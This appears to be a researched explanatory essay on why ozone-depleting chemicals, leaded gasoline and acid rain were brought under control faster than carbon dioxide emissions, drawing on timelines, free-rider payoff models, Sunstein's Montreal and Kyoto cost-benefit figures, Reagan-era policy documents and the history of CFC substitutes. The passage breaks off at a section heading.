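# Why ozone depletion, leaded gasoline and acid rain were governed faster than climate change

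## The four problems and how long each took to control

Ozone depletion, leaded gasoline, acid rain and climate change all involve useful products or fuels that released harmful substances into the air. Much of the harm fell on people other than the buyer and the seller. Governments have cut ozone-depleting chemicals, lead in gasoline and sulfur emissions steeply across much of the world. Emissions of carbon dioxide, the main cause of climate change, kept growing through most of the same period.

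The usual explanations for why these three problems were controlled faster than climate change concern how much the cleanup cost, who had to pay for it and how easily anyone could refuse. Testing these explanations requires a timeline, and the timeline is less tidy than the familiar success story. Medical scientists objected to leaded gasoline before it went on sale, but companies sold it for half a century before the United States began to phase it out.

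### How each pollutant does its damage

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as refrigerants, propellants and solvents, did the most to deplete the ozone layer, the part of the stratosphere where ozone (O₃) blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so over several years they drift up to where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), and the resulting chlorine monoxide gives that atom up when it meets a loose oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). This frees the chlorine to react again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction binds it. The loss is worst over Antarctica, where clouds in the very cold winter air turn chlorine into reactive forms and the returning sunlight starts the destruction. Scientific American's *Whatever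 happened to the ozone hole, acid rain and DDT?* describes the result as a hole that opens every spring, which three British scientists reported in 1985.

Adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline raised its octane rating, which measures how well the fuel resists "knock", the badly timed burning that rattles and can damage an engine. *Finally, the end of leaded gas* (Lobet, 2021) puts the dose at three grams per gallon. When the fuel burned, the lead left the exhaust pipe as fine particles. People breathed some of these in, and the lead passed from their lungs into their blood. The rest settled on streets, soil and crops, and children in particular swallowed it with dust and food. Blood carries lead to the brain and most other organs, and in children it impairs mental development.

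Coal contains sulfur, and burning it makes sulfur dioxide (SO₂). In the air, the gas gains another oxygen atom to become sulfur trioxide, which combines with water to make sulfuric acid (SO₃ + H₂O → H₂SO₄). Wind can carry the pollution hundreds of miles before rain or snow brings it down. Works in Progress' *The end of acid rain* (2023) reports that rain measured in the 1960s at Hubbard Brook, a research forest in the United States, had a pH of 3.7, compared with a normal 5.6. Each step on the pH scale is a tenfold change in acidity, so that rain was about 80 times as acidic as normal. The acid washes calcium and other nutrients out of soil and flushes aluminum into lakes and streams, where it poisons fish.

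Burning coal, oil or gas produces carbon dioxide (CO₂), which warms the planet by slowing its loss of heat. Sunlight passes through the gas and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. CO₂ absorbs part of that radiation and sends some of it back down. Less heat escapes to space than arrives from the sun, so the surface warms until the two match again. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the concentration of CO₂ in the atmosphere will reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54 percent above its preindustrial level.

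### Harms that fade and harms that accumulate

How long a pollutant keeps doing harm after emissions stop depends largely on how long it stays in the air. If emissions are steady, the amount in the air levels off at roughly the yearly emissions multiplied by the pollutant's average lifetime in years. Sulfur dioxide and lead from exhaust stay in the air for days or weeks, so the air never holds much more than the last few weeks' emissions, and levels fall almost immediately after a cut. The two most common CFCs last about 50 and 100 years. If all emissions of the shorter-lived one stopped tomorrow, the amount in the air would fall by only about 2 percent a year.

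Countries have phased out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), as reported in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). Yet WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of those substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by only about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. The same release projects that ozone will return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment and may be too early. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research in which space debris and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as factory raw materials delay recovery by up to a decade.

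The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because an unusually large polar vortex (the ring of winds that isolates the cold polar air) prolonged the depletion. NASA ozone researcher Paul Newman, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), estimates that the 2026 hole, at 10.5 million square miles, could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

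Carbon dioxide is even harder to control. Oceans and plants absorb part of each year's emissions, but some stays in the air for many centuries, and warming continues until net emissions fall to about zero. Halving a country's carbon dioxide emissions therefore only slows the warming it adds, whereas halving its sulfur emissions halves its contribution to acid rain by the next month.

Lead and acid rain leave residues too. Blood lead drops soon after lead leaves the fuel, but lead stays in soil and dust, as BBC's *The environmental disasters we've almost fixed* points out, and children do not regain the mental ability they lose to it. Lakes and soils can naturally neutralize some acid, so they could recover once emissions fell. Persistence alone cannot explain the difference in speed. CFCs accumulate much as carbon dioxide does, yet governments agreed to control them sooner after the first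 warning than any of the other pollutants.

### The warnings about tetraethyl lead, 1922 to 1926

Researchers at General Motors found in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock. In *ETHYL*, Kovarik (2005) uses company and government files to reconstruct what followed. In 1922, scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale wrote to warn the company of the danger. The chemist Charles Kraus, who had worked on the compound for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether the compound might endanger public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the General Motors work, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously. He conceded that it had no experimental data, and leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

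The argument became public in October 1924, when workers making tetraethyl lead, the gasoline additive, at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within about a week. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told newspapers that the additive was among the most dangerous things in the country, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded gasoline. Midgley responded by pouring the additive over his hands in front of reporters.

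In May 1925 the Public Health Service held a conference on leaded gasoline for more than a hundred people from industry and public health. The industry's main defense was that nothing else would stop engine knock. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the leading American authority on industrial poisons, told the companies to drop lead and find a substitute. A committee of medical experts then studied garage and filling-station workers for some months and reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. Its members added that they had studied few people for a short time, that wider use might create a greater hazard, and that the investigation must continue. Instead it stopped for about forty years, and most of the research in that period came from a laboratory whose director was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive.

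Kovarik writes as a critic of the industry, and other historians have been more willing to accept that engines of the time needed lead. That dispute does not affect the dates of the warnings. Later participants had forgotten the warnings. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although it had reported on the earlier bans sixty years before.

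### The timeline

How long each problem took to control depends on which events count as the start and the end, and each problem has several possible starts and ends. The end can be a law, a treaty or a fall in emissions. The fall in emissions matters most, because only that reduces the harm.

The starting date is harder to determine, except for CFCs. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone, and there was no comparable earlier warning. Acid rain has two plausible starting dates. Robert Angus Smith, a chemist who spent two decades sampling British rain, named the problem in 1872 and linked it to coal smoke and dying plants around Manchester. In the late 1960s, the Swedish scientist Svante Odén combined records from 600 lakes with rain measurements and showed that pollution from abroad was acidifying Scandinavian waters and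 reducing fish catches.

For climate change, the count could start from at least three dates. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much a rise in carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, but he expected the warming to be pleasant, so his paper was more a prediction than a warning. In 1965 a panel of science advisers told the US president that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate in harmful ways. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.5 to 4.5°C, a range that stood for decades.

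The table lists an early national control for each problem. It is hard to identify the first with certainty, because governments introduced limits on lead and sulfur piecemeal and for mixed reasons.

| Problem | First published warning | Early national control | First binding international control | Size and date of the emission cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and the ozone layer | 1974 | 1978: US ban on most aerosol uses | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 99% of ozone-depleting substances out of use by 2026, in the WMO figure that Infostart reports |
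| Leaded gasoline | 1924 in newspapers; 1922 in private letters | 1973: US schedule for reducing lead content | No worldwide treaty; the European Community banned most leaded gasoline in 2000 | Lead content of US gasoline down more than 98%, 1970–1986, according to Kovarik; road use ended worldwide in 2021 |
| Acid rain | 1872 as a local problem; late 1960s as an international one | 1971: US air-quality standards, written for health; 1990: US limits aimed at acid rain | 1985: Helsinki Protocol, a 30% cut by 1993 | Europe down 39%, 1987–1993, and 84% by 2021; US down more than 90%, 1990–2019, according to Works in Progress |
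| Climate change | 1896, 1965 or 1979 | 1990: Finland's carbon tax | 1997: Kyoto Protocol, in force from 2005 | None worldwide: Global Carbon Project projects total CO₂ emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, up from 42.8 billion |

### How the starting point changes the ranking

Counted from the first warning, ozone depletion is the fast case by a wide margin, with thirteen years from Molina and Rowland's paper to a binding treaty. Leaded gasoline is slow. Fifty-one years separate the letters of 1922 from the first US schedule of reductions, and ninety-nine separate them from the last sale to motorists. In 2002, 117 countries still used the fuel, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a release from the United Nations Environment Programme. The last of them, Algeria, stopped in July 2021. (Kannampilly (2021), in *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*,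 draws attention to the same gap.)

Climate policy looks less exceptional beside that record. By 2026, 47 years had passed since the 1979 report. In 1969, 47 years after the first letters about tetraethyl lead, nearly all American gasoline contained it, and the average lead content had not yet peaked. The claim that the world dealt with lead faster than with carbon therefore holds only if the count for lead starts sometime after the 1920s.

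1965 is a reasonable year to start counting for both lead and carbon dioxide, because each was the subject of a well-documented warning that year. The geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about a thousand times its natural amount of lead, and the president's advisers reported on carbon dioxide. The United States took eight years from then to issue a schedule for reducing lead in gasoline and twenty-one to remove more than 98 percent of it. For carbon dioxide, twenty-five years passed before any country taxed it, and after sixty-one years the world total was still rising. Starting in 1965 makes the control of lead look faster than it was, because it leaves out the forty years in which the industry largely controlled the research.

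The choice of end point matters as much. The first binding treaty on sulfur came less than twenty years after Odén's work, and the Kyoto Protocol came eighteen years after the 1979 report. Measured by treaties, climate change was addressed about as quickly as acid rain. The difference appears only in emissions. Europe's sulfur emissions fell by 39 percent in six years, while global carbon emissions were higher in 2026 than when the Kyoto Protocol was signed. Fossil-fuel emissions alone were heading for a dip of 0.4 percent that year, which Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) links to the effect of the Iran conflict on oil use.

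"Faster" is therefore defensible in a limited sense. Once governments had adopted limits on CFCs, lead or sulfur, most of the emissions were eliminated within about three decades in the places where the limits applied. In the United States, this took thirteen years from the first schedule for lead and at most twenty-nine years from the 1990 law for sulfur. The amount of CFCs in the air peaked around 2000, about thirteen years after the treaty. Because the amount of a long-lived gas in the air can fall only when emissions drop below the rate at which nature removes it, CFC emissions must already have fallen a long way by then. Carbon dioxide emissions have not fallen comparably worldwide since their first national control or first treaty.

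The figures for lead and sulfur are national or regional, while the figure for carbon is global. Comparing them at the same scale would narrow the gap, because dozens of countries have lowered their carbon emissions and sulfur remains a growing concern in India. Governments also tend to impose strict limits when they expect compliance to be cheap, so measuring from the first strict limit leaves out the years in which they were unwilling to act. Part of the speed may therefore reflect the timing of the law as much as the nature of the problem.

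### Terms and candidate explanations

Abatement means cutting emissions of a pollutant. Its cost usually rises as the cuts go deeper, so economists look at the marginal abatement cost, the cost of cutting one more unit. A power company might remove its first tons of sulfur cheaply by buying cleaner coal and pay far more to remove the last ones. A substitute is a product or process that does the same job as the polluting one without causing the same harm, as unleaded gasoline does for drivers. A good substitute can make abatement cheap, but abatement can also be cheap without one, as when a coal plant adds a filter to its smokestack and otherwise runs as before.

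A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. An intact ozone layer and a stable climate are both public goods. Such goods are prone to free riding, which means benefiting from others' emission cuts without making one's own. The temptation is weaker when the benefit is mostly domestic. A government that takes lead out of its country's gasoline mainly protects that country's children, whatever its neighbors do.

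The explanations on offer for the difference in speed are these:

- cheap abatement
- available substitutes
- a small number of producers
- clear attribution of the harm to its source
- harm that falls close to those who pay for the cuts
- early movers, the states or firms that restrict a harm before an international agreement requires it
- treaties that penalize staying out

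## What a country gains and pays when it acts alone or with others

Several of these explanations depend on what a government gains or pays when it cuts emissions. If a pollutant crosses borders, the country that cuts it bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country the pollutant would have harmed. The country's payoff is its share of the benefit minus that cost.

### When acting alone pays

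Suppose that one country's cut costs it c and brings the whole world a benefit worth b, of which the country itself receives a share s. Acting alone gives it a payoff of sb − c. If n similar countries all make the same cut, each receives its share of n benefits but pays for only one cut, so its payoff rises to nsb − c. That leaves three possibilities:

- If c is less than sb, the country gains by cutting alone.
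- If c lies between sb and nsb, the country loses by cutting alone, but every country gains if all of them cut.
- If c is more than nsb, every country loses even if all of them cut.

In this example, ten identical countries can each cut pollution, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a $3 benefit. The table shows one country's payoff at three different costs per cut.

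| Cost of the cut | It cuts alone | All ten cut | It holds out while the other nine cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | +$1 | +$28 | +$27 |
| $10 | −$7 | +$20 | +$27 |
| $40 | −$37 | −$10 | +$27 |

If cutting costs $2, every country does better by cutting, whatever the others do. At $10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves $7 by not cutting, whatever the others do, yet all ten would be better off if everyone cut than if nobody did. A promise to cut does not remove that incentive, so a treaty has to make holding out more costly or cutting more rewarding. At $40, a treaty that bound all ten to cut would leave them all worse off.

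Large countries have more reason to act alone than small ones. If five of the ten countries merged, the new country would gain $15 from each cut it made, so a cut that cost $10 would be worth making even without a treaty.

Governments also choose how much to cut. If a ton of pollution does $100 of harm worldwide, including $10 at home, a government that considers only its own country would stop when the cost of cutting another ton reaches $10. Governments that considered everyone's harm would continue until that cost reached $100. A free-riding government may therefore still make some low-cost cuts.

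### The sums for Montreal and Kyoto

Sunstein's 2007 law review article *Of Montreal and Kyoto* uses this reasoning to explain why the United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol on CFCs but refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. His Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He compiled the Kyoto figures from *Warming the World*, a 2000 book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

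| | Cost to the US | Benefit to the US, acting alone | Benefit to the US, acting with others | Benefit per dollar, alone | Benefit per dollar, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (1985 dollars) | $21 billion | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion | $65 | $170 |
| Kyoto (1990 dollars) | $325 billion | none | $12 billion | none | 4 cents |

Only the ratios are comparable, because the rows use dollars of different years. (Sunstein does subtract one treaty's cost from the other's, and he gets $313 billion where his own tables give $304 billion.)

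On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, but would have lost by meeting its Kyoto target even if every other party had met its own. Sunstein concludes that neither treaty solved a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. The zero for acting alone on Kyoto rests on his assumption that American cuts on that scale would not noticeably reduce American damage.

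His figures for the whole world show the same contrast, though a smaller one. He puts the Montreal Protocol's benefits at about $1.1 trillion and its costs at $235 billion, a ratio of nearly five to one. He puts Kyoto's benefits at $96 billion and its costs at $217 billion or $338 billion. The lower cost counts Eastern Europe's income from selling emission rights as a gain.

The United States stood to gain a lot from cutting CFCs alone, but the projections that Sunstein reports give a reason why it also wanted a treaty. Without controls, the ozone layer was projected to thin by 15.7 percent by 2050. American cuts alone would have limited the loss to 10.4 percent, and the treaty would have limited it to 1.9 percent. By 2100, the loss would have been 50 percent without controls, 49 percent with American cuts alone and 1.2 percent under the treaty. Other countries' use of CFCs was growing, so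 the United States could only delay the damage by acting alone.

Officials at the time made the same point more bluntly. In a memo in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a working group told the Cabinet that regulation by the United States alone "would not be effective in protecting the ozone layer". In *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), its talking points for a June meeting with Reagan, the Council of Economic Advisers warned that other producing countries "would get a free ride". These statements are compatible with a benefit of $1,373 billion from acting alone only if postponing the damage was itself worth a great deal.

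American industry also faced the prospect of paying for CFC cuts even without a treaty. An environmental group had sued EPA, and a court order gave the agency until 1 December 1987 to propose a decision on whether the United States needed further CFC rules. The Clean Air Act set a low threshold for requiring them. A government that may have to impose cuts anyway can treat other countries' cuts as almost pure gain, and EPA estimated that those cuts were worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States.

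### What drives the figures

Most of the benefit of the Montreal Protocol is avoided deaths. EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs, and about 200,000 if countries halved their use. It projected that the same cut would reduce cataract cases from more than 25 million to two million. These totals depend on how fast CFC use would have grown and how far ahead the analyst counts. The worldwide estimate behind Sunstein's global figures stops at 2060 and includes only 333,500 avoided deaths, less than a tenth of EPA's number for the United States.

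The discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future benefits, matters almost as much. At a rate r, a benefit worth B in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t. A benefit worth $1,000 a century from now is worth about $138 today at 2 percent and less than $8 at 5 percent. DeCanio (2003) recounts in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that officials recognized the choice of rate was partly ethical. Once they gave future generations equal standing, he writes, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favored regulation.

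Neither choice is likely to reverse the result for CFCs. Even if EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, unilateral cuts would still have returned more than six dollars for each dollar spent.

The Kyoto Protocol looks like a poor deal mainly because it would have achieved so little. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100. The treaty set no limits for China, India or other developing countries, whose emissions were growing fastest. It required rich countries only to bring their emissions slightly below 1990 levels, and it could do nothing about the greenhouse gas already in the air.

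The cost depended on how freely countries could trade emission rights, because trading lets a country where cuts are expensive pay for cheaper ones elsewhere. Nordhaus and Boyer put the cost to the United States at $852 billion with no effective trading, $325 billion with trading among the countries that had targets and $91 billion with worldwide trading. Even the lowest figure is more than seven times the $12 billion benefit. Other forecasts varied even more widely. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration forecast that a family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household, a figure Sunstein considers wildly inflated.

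This judgment applies only to one weak treaty. A treaty that covered every large emitter would cost more but prevent far more warming, and Sunstein thinks a well-designed one would serve the world's interest. Climate change may well be a prisoner's dilemma even though the Kyoto Protocol, on these numbers, was a poor solution to it.

### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

Sunstein also claims that a study of costs and benefits helped decide American policy on CFCs. Such studies were unusually important under Reagan. Di Gregorio (2024), in *The American Presidency's Discretionary Power*, describes a 1981 executive order that let the White House budget office weigh the costs and benefits of proposed regulations and hold them back. The order hindered EPA's rules more than those of any other agency.

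In November 1986 the State Department set the American negotiating aims as a freeze on emissions, followed by cuts that might reach 95 percent. In early 1987 the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and allies in the budget office and several departments began to question the science and the cost. They particularly opposed the step in the draft treaty that would deepen the cut from 20 percent to 50.

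The Council of Economic Advisers, three economists who advise the president, had at first been skeptical of regulation. On 15 May one of them, Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, asked for a paragraph on costs and benefits in the papers going to the Cabinet. He used EPA's risk assessment, in which a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent 992,900 deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. He valued those lives at about $1.3 trillion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1. The further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, worth $106 billion, and he thought it was probably worth its cost too.

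The estimate was low in that it left out cataracts, nonfatal cancers and damage to crops. But it may have been too high in other ways, because it assumed no change in people's behavior and no medical breakthrough, as the Council acknowledged in its notes for the Cabinet meeting, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library file. People who covered up or stayed indoors would have had fewer cancers, though the Council pointed out that giving up time outdoors is also a loss.

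The Cabinet meeting of 20 May settled nothing. After a meeting on 18 June, Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not yet have answers. By 24 June he had initialed every option that the State Department and EPA supported. The National Security Archive (2024), a research organization that publishes declassified documents, calls what happened between those two dates "something of a mystery". The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, gave the main credit to Secretary of State George Shultz. The Archive thinks the Council's analysis must also have played a major role, and notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives that month.

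In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann attributes the American position to a coalition of scientists and officials at EPA, NASA and the State Department, who prevailed despite long resistance from the White House. He rejects the idea that cost-benefit analysis drove that position. American CFC makers also wanted their European competitors to face similar rules.

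The dates support much of his argument. The United States had banned most aerosol uses nine years before Moore wrote his memo, and the State Department was seeking cuts of up to 95 percent six months before the memo. EPA dated the final version of its own *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) almost a year after countries signed the treaty. The Council's study therefore cannot have created the American position, but it could have helped save it, because it countered Hodel's side with the kind of argument that side usually relied on. Grundmann goes too far if he means that Reagan only resisted, since the documents show that Reagan himself overruled the opponents.

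Sunstein also makes a weaker claim, that officials and legislators needed only a rough sense that the benefits were large and the costs small, whether or not they had read a study. This is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any decision can be explained this way after it has been made.

### Whether the sums explain the rejection of Kyoto

Nordhaus and Boyer's figures can illustrate what US senators believed about Kyoto, but they cannot have influenced their vote, because the book appeared three years after it. In 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 votes to none that the United States should not accept a treaty that would seriously harm its economy or that set no limits for developing countries over the same period.

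Daniel Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, doubts that cost-benefit thinking mattered much even in this loose sense. A US government official for most of the 1990s, he recalls that agencies disagreed about how to use such analysis and that no commonly accepted study guided policy. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, a Senate reluctant to approve environmental treaties and a George W. Bush administration with close ties to the oil industry. When one of Magraw's staff asked Bush in 2001 why he would not sign the treaty, Bush said it "wouldn't be cool". Some scholars go further than Magraw and argue that conflict within countries explains climate policy better than free riding does.

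Bush wrote to senators that the treaty exempted 80 percent of the world and would seriously harm the American economy, which fits Sunstein's account much better than Magraw's. Politicians can offer such reasons after deciding on other grounds, so the letter does not refute Magraw, but it does show that the exemption of China and India was central to the public case against the treaty.

Magraw also thinks that uncertainty about climate damage, especially about abrupt changes such as a shutdown of the Gulf Stream, makes any estimate close to meaningless. He adds that cost-benefit analysis relies on market prices and so cannot count harms that markets ignore. That objection is too strong, since Moore put a value on deaths from skin cancer even though nobody buys or sells the ozone layer's protection.

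His best point is that developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed they would cut their own emissions, and that negotiators saw Kyoto as the first of several steps. In the model above, the number of countries that cut is fixed. But if cutting first persuades others to follow, a country's payoff includes the chance of a larger agreement later, which Nordhaus and Boyer's figure of 0.03°C doesn't include. Nobody knows how large that chance was, because the United States never made the cuts.

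In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Peter Orszag and Dinan accept that governments respond to domestic costs and benefits but find that Sunstein's remedies would fail under the projections he uses. In those projections, warming of 2.5°C costs India 4.93 percent of its GDP, western Europe 2.83 percent, the United States 0.45 percent and China 0.22 percent, while Russia gains. Worldwide trading of emission rights would make cuts cheaper overall without changing who benefits from them. Giving China generous rights to sell would improve the bargain for China at American expense. A treaty can therefore be good for the world as a whole and still offer a poor return to the United States and China, whose emissions matter most.

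Orszag and Dinan then question the damage figures. Nordhaus and Boyer had converted a small probability of a catastrophe that would take a quarter of world income into a modest certain loss, and divided that loss among countries. Orszag and Dinan argue that this hides the main reason to cut emissions, which is similar to the reason people insure their houses even though the premiums exceed the average loss. A catastrophe in one region would also spread to others, so the low figure for the United States may be falsely reassuring.

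### Newer estimates of climate damage

Kyoto's cost to the United States was about 27 times its benefit, according to old estimates. If the benefit grows in proportion to the damage from warming, a crude calculation suggests that the treaty would have broken even if 2.5°C of warming cost the country about 12 percent of its GDP, rather than the estimated 0.45 percent.

Some recent work finds damage on that scale. *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming* (2025), by Timothy Neal, Ben Newell and Andy Pitman, recalculates earlier models that linked each country's growth only to its own weather, adding weather in the rest of the world, which affects a country through trade. This raised the projected loss of world output per person by 2100, if emissions stay very high, from about 11 percent to about 40 percent. In a working paper first released in 2024, the economists Adrien Bilal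 and Diego Känzig estimate that each degree of warming reduces world output by more than a tenth. They conclude that cutting emissions would be worth the cost to the United States even if it acted alone. If they are right, the United States has the same kind of incentive to cut emissions that EPA found it had to cut CFCs.

Estimates this large are still uncertain. In December 2025 the journal *Nature* retracted a prominent 2024 paper that had projected a 19 percent loss of world income by mid-century, after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results. The newer studies suggest that the Kyoto-era figure for American damage was much too low, but their own estimates differ.

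Higher estimates also have not led the US government to act as the model would predict. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group that had calculated the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide for use in federal regulation.

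## Substitutes for CFCs: found before the treaty or because of it

EPA's low estimate of the Montreal Protocol's cost depended on how easily industry could replace CFCs. Writers on the treaty disagree about whether industry already had substitutes in 1987. Sunstein holds that American manufacturers had begun moving to safe alternatives before the treaty, and the *New York Times* wrote in 2002 that the treaty succeeded largely because substitutes "were readily available". Benedick, the American negotiator, believed that the treaty had moved industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. The economist Eugenie Dugoua points out in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023) that Benedick cited only press articles for this claim.

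If substitutes for CFCs were ready before the treaty, the treaty mostly formalized cuts that were cheap anyway, and a similar one would achieve little against a pollutant that nobody can yet replace. But if firms developed the substitutes because of the treaty, governments need not wait for a substitute before setting limits.

### Which uses had a replacement in 1987

Makers of hairspray and deodorant could replace CFCs almost at once by using hydrocarbon propellants such as butane, or by selling the product as a pump spray, cream or stick. The alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry organized its own switch, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), by Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, who worked on the phaseout and write as admirers of it. Yet these sprays still made up more than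 a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances in 1987, weighted by the damage each substance does, because Europe and most other regions had kept using CFCs in them. Countries in those regions could meet much of a 50 percent cut by copying what American firms had done ten years earlier.

Makers of foam cups, plates and egg cartons could switch to HCFC-22, which chemical companies already produced in bulk. It has only 5 percent of the ozone-depleting capacity of the CFCs it replaced, according to the General Accounting Office's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989). American regulators approved it for food packaging in 1988, and many packaging makers promised to stop using CFCs by the end of that year.

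The other uses were harder. The table includes halons, bromine compounds in fire extinguishers that the treaty also covered.

| Use | What users could do in 1987 | What they still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic and household sprays | Switch to hydrocarbons, pumps or sticks | Almost nothing |
| Foam food packaging | Switch to HCFC-22 | Approval for contact with food |
| Cleaning electronics and metal parts | Capture and reuse the solvent | New cleaning methods, and military specifications that allowed them |
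| Refrigeration and air conditioning | Reduce leaks and recycle the refrigerant | New refrigerants, toxicity tests and redesigned equipment |
| Insulating foam | Use materials that insulated less well | A new gas to form the bubbles |
| Fire extinguishers (halons) | Release less halon in tests and training | A replacement for some uses |

Dugoua likens the problem, as it looked in 1987, to a marginal abatement cost curve that began low and flat, then grew steeper and more uncertain. Both sides of the dispute can therefore find examples. The treaty seems to have required little change in sprays and food trays, but for refrigerators it seems to have required products that nobody yet sold.

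### Why HCFCs and HFCs were the obvious candidates

CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. This makes them nonflammable and low in toxicity, but also stable enough to reach the stratosphere. Chemists wanted a molecule with less chlorine that would still boil at the right temperature and run in similar equipment. They could get one by replacing chlorine with hydrogen. CFC-12, the refrigerant in car air conditioners, is CCl₂F₂. Replacing one of its chlorine atoms with hydrogen gives HCFC-22 (CHClF₂), and replacing both gives HFC-32 (CH₂F₂), which has no chlorine to attack ozone.

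The hydrogen also helps because reactive molecules in the lower air can pull it off, so most of an HCFC breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. But too much hydrogen makes a compound flammable, which narrowed the choice of substitutes.

Chemists had known these families for decades, and the earliest patents on them date from the 1930s. Dugoua therefore considers the substitutes new to the industry but not new to the world. Firms still had to find out how to make them cheaply on a large scale, whether people could safely breathe them for years, and what else in the equipment would have to change. HFC-134a, which eventually replaced CFC-12 in cars, has a similar vapor pressure but does not mix with the mineral oil that lubricated the old compressors.

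### Why firms stopped looking around 1981

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, began searching for alternatives in the mid-1970s and published its findings in 1980. It had found compounds that met its environmental criteria and had the right physical properties for some uses, but not all. Manufacturers stopped this research around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and the threat of regulation had faded. American industry had blocked an EPA proposal to freeze CFC use in products other than sprays, and the new Reagan administration opposed regulation in general.

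The substitutes cost more than CFCs, but consumers could still have afforded them. Andersen and colleagues recall that in 1987 a team of experts convened by EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. A car's air conditioner held roughly a kilogram of refrigerant, so the substitute would have added less than ten dollars to the price of the car, plus the cost of redesigning the equipment. But a chemical company would have found few buyers for it while CFC-12 remained legal.

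DuPont gave much the same account in September 1986, when it first supported worldwide limits on CFCs. It said that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentive to commercialize the substitutes. With that incentive, it thought companies could introduce them in volume in about five years, after toxicity tests, new factories and changes to equipment. DuPont had an interest in explaining its inaction this way, but its account is consistent with the end of the research in 1981. It contradicts both the claim that substitutes were ready and the claim that nobody knew what they would be.

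After governments signed the treaty in September 1987, the companies began to spend heavily. GAO reported that DuPont expected to put more than $30 million into alternatives in 1988, and that the British company ICI was spending about $83 million on its search. Allied-Signal, another American producer, planned to spend more than $250 million over ten years. Frieherr's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*, a report from the time, describes a race among chemical companies set off by the treaty and DuPont's decision to comply with it. Competitors also paid jointly for toxicity tests, which saved them from repeating one another's work. Carmakers announced together that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as they could get it, although it did not yet have full regulatory approval and no factory was producing it commercially. That promise gave chemical companies the confidence to build plants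 well before the treaty would have required it.

Economists call this kind of response induced innovation. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when something firms use becomes more expensive, they direct their research toward using less of it. A credible limit on a chemical has the same effect as a higher price. It can redirect research before it comes into force, because research takes years and firms plan for the prices they expect.

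### Dugoua's count of patents and articles

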